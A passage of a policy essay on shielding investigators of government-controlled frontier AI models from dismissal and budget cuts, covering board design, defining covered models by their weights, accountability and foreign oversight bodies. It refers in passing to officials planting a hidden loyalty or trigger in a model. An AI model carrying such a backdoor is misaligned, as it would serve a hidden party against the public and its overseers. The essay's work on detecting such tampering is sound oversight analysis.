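Placing the reviewers in the legislative branch would add protection, because the White House budget office releases money in installments to executive agencies but not to Congress's own agencies. Congress could still cut their budget, however. In 2025 the House Appropriations Committee proposed cutting GAO's budget by nearly half, before Congress kept it roughly level. Advance funding would protect the reviewers against both branches for a few years, although a later Congress could take back any unspent money.

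### How safe is the legislative branch?

The legislative branch offers protection against dismissal and budget cuts, but calling an office legislative isn't enough. The Copyright Office is part of the Library of Congress, yet the administration is trying to remove its head, Shira Perlmutter. The administration has argued that the ruling in favor of a Federal Reserve governor doesn't entitle her to stay during the lawsuit (Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*). The government can plausibly call the Copyright Office's work executive because the president appoints the Librarian of Congress and the office issues regulations.

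An investigator for a national model should avoid both features. Congressional leaders of the two parties could each choose two members of a four-person governing board, which would hire the technical director. No single leader could dismiss the director, and the body would have no power to regulate, prosecute or order a shutdown. Because the board could split evenly, two votes should be enough to start an inspection and send the results to Congress, while dismissing the director should take three.

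GAO already has some of these protections. If the comptroller general's post is vacant, a designated GAO official becomes acting head, as happened when Gene Dodaro's term ended in December 2025. But GAO can also sue the executive branch for withholding money that Congress has approved, and an administration might use that power to argue that GAO's head is an executive official. A separate unit that only investigated would be easier to defend in court.

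### Renaming the model

The program can also keep every reviewer in office but move the model out of their reach. Officials might call the model a prototype, transfer it to another agency, or put it in a new secret compartment that the reviewers had no access to. If the law covered only "frontier models", officials could argue that a smaller copy no longer qualified.

The law should therefore apply to a model's weights, whatever officials call them. It could cover any model that a federal agency trains or controls and that took more than a set amount of computing power to train, plus every model made from it by retraining, shrinking or copying. A model would stay covered if it moved to a contractor or a different network. A fixed computing threshold would become outdated as methods improved, so the reviewers should be able to lower it after notifying Congress. But lowering it might count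 as making a binding rule, which a purely investigative body can't safely do. For such a body, Congress would have to write the definition and update it every year or two.

Someone must also settle disputes about whether a particular model is covered. The definition is useless if the program decides, but reviewers with that power could gradually extend their authority to all government software. A better rule would treat a disputed model as covered for 30 days while a court with technical advisers decided. The reviewers would still depend on chip records and whistleblowers to find models that the program never declared.

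### Who would hold the reviewers to account?

Critics could object that these protections would leave the reviewers answerable to nobody. Roberts made this argument about independent agencies in *Slaughter*. He wrote that insulating officials from the president often just makes them more subservient to Congress. He also argued that when one elected person is responsible for the executive branch, voters know whom to blame for its mistakes.

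The argument is strong against an insulated board with a veto. If the board wrongly blocked a model that could have stopped an attack, voters couldn't dismiss its members, and the president could fairly say that the board had made the decision. The argument is much weaker against an investigator who only reports. Voters can't blame a president for a secret loyalty they don't know about, so in a classified program the investigator helps make Roberts's kind of accountability possible.

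Officials who hold secrets and are protected from dismissal can themselves be dangerous. J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI and its predecessor for 48 years. He had no formal protection from removal, but presidents hesitated to dismiss him, partly because of what he might have in his files. Congress later limited FBI directors to a single ten-year term. Reviewers who know which official planted a loyalty in a model, or which trigger sets it off, could gain similar influence. They should serve one fixed term, perhaps six years, and hand over all their records when they leave. Congress should be able to remove its own investigators for misconduct by a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so that one party could rarely do it alone.

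Other democracies have tried to protect overseers while keeping some way to remove bad ones. In Britain, the prime minister needs a vote of both houses of Parliament to remove a judicial commissioner mid-term, except in narrow cases such as bankruptcy or a prison sentence. A government with a parliamentary majority could probably win that vote, but it would have to ask for it in public. But terms last only three years and are renewable, so a commissioner who wants another term has a reason not to annoy the government.

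In Germany, a parliamentary panel elects the judicial members of the Independent Control Council for 12 years, and they have the independence of judges. In the Netherlands, the government appoints TIB's members for six years from candidates whom the lower house of parliament nominates, and can dismiss them only on grounds set out in law.

After *Slaughter*, Congress probably can't copy any of these rules for an executive board that holds a veto, but it could use most of them for an investigator of its own. The German term seems too long for a field as fast-changing as AI, since a reviewer appointed in 2014 would have had to go from early image classifiers to frontier models. But a single, nonrenewable term would be worth borrowing, because reviewers who can't be reappointed have less reason to please the people who appointed them.
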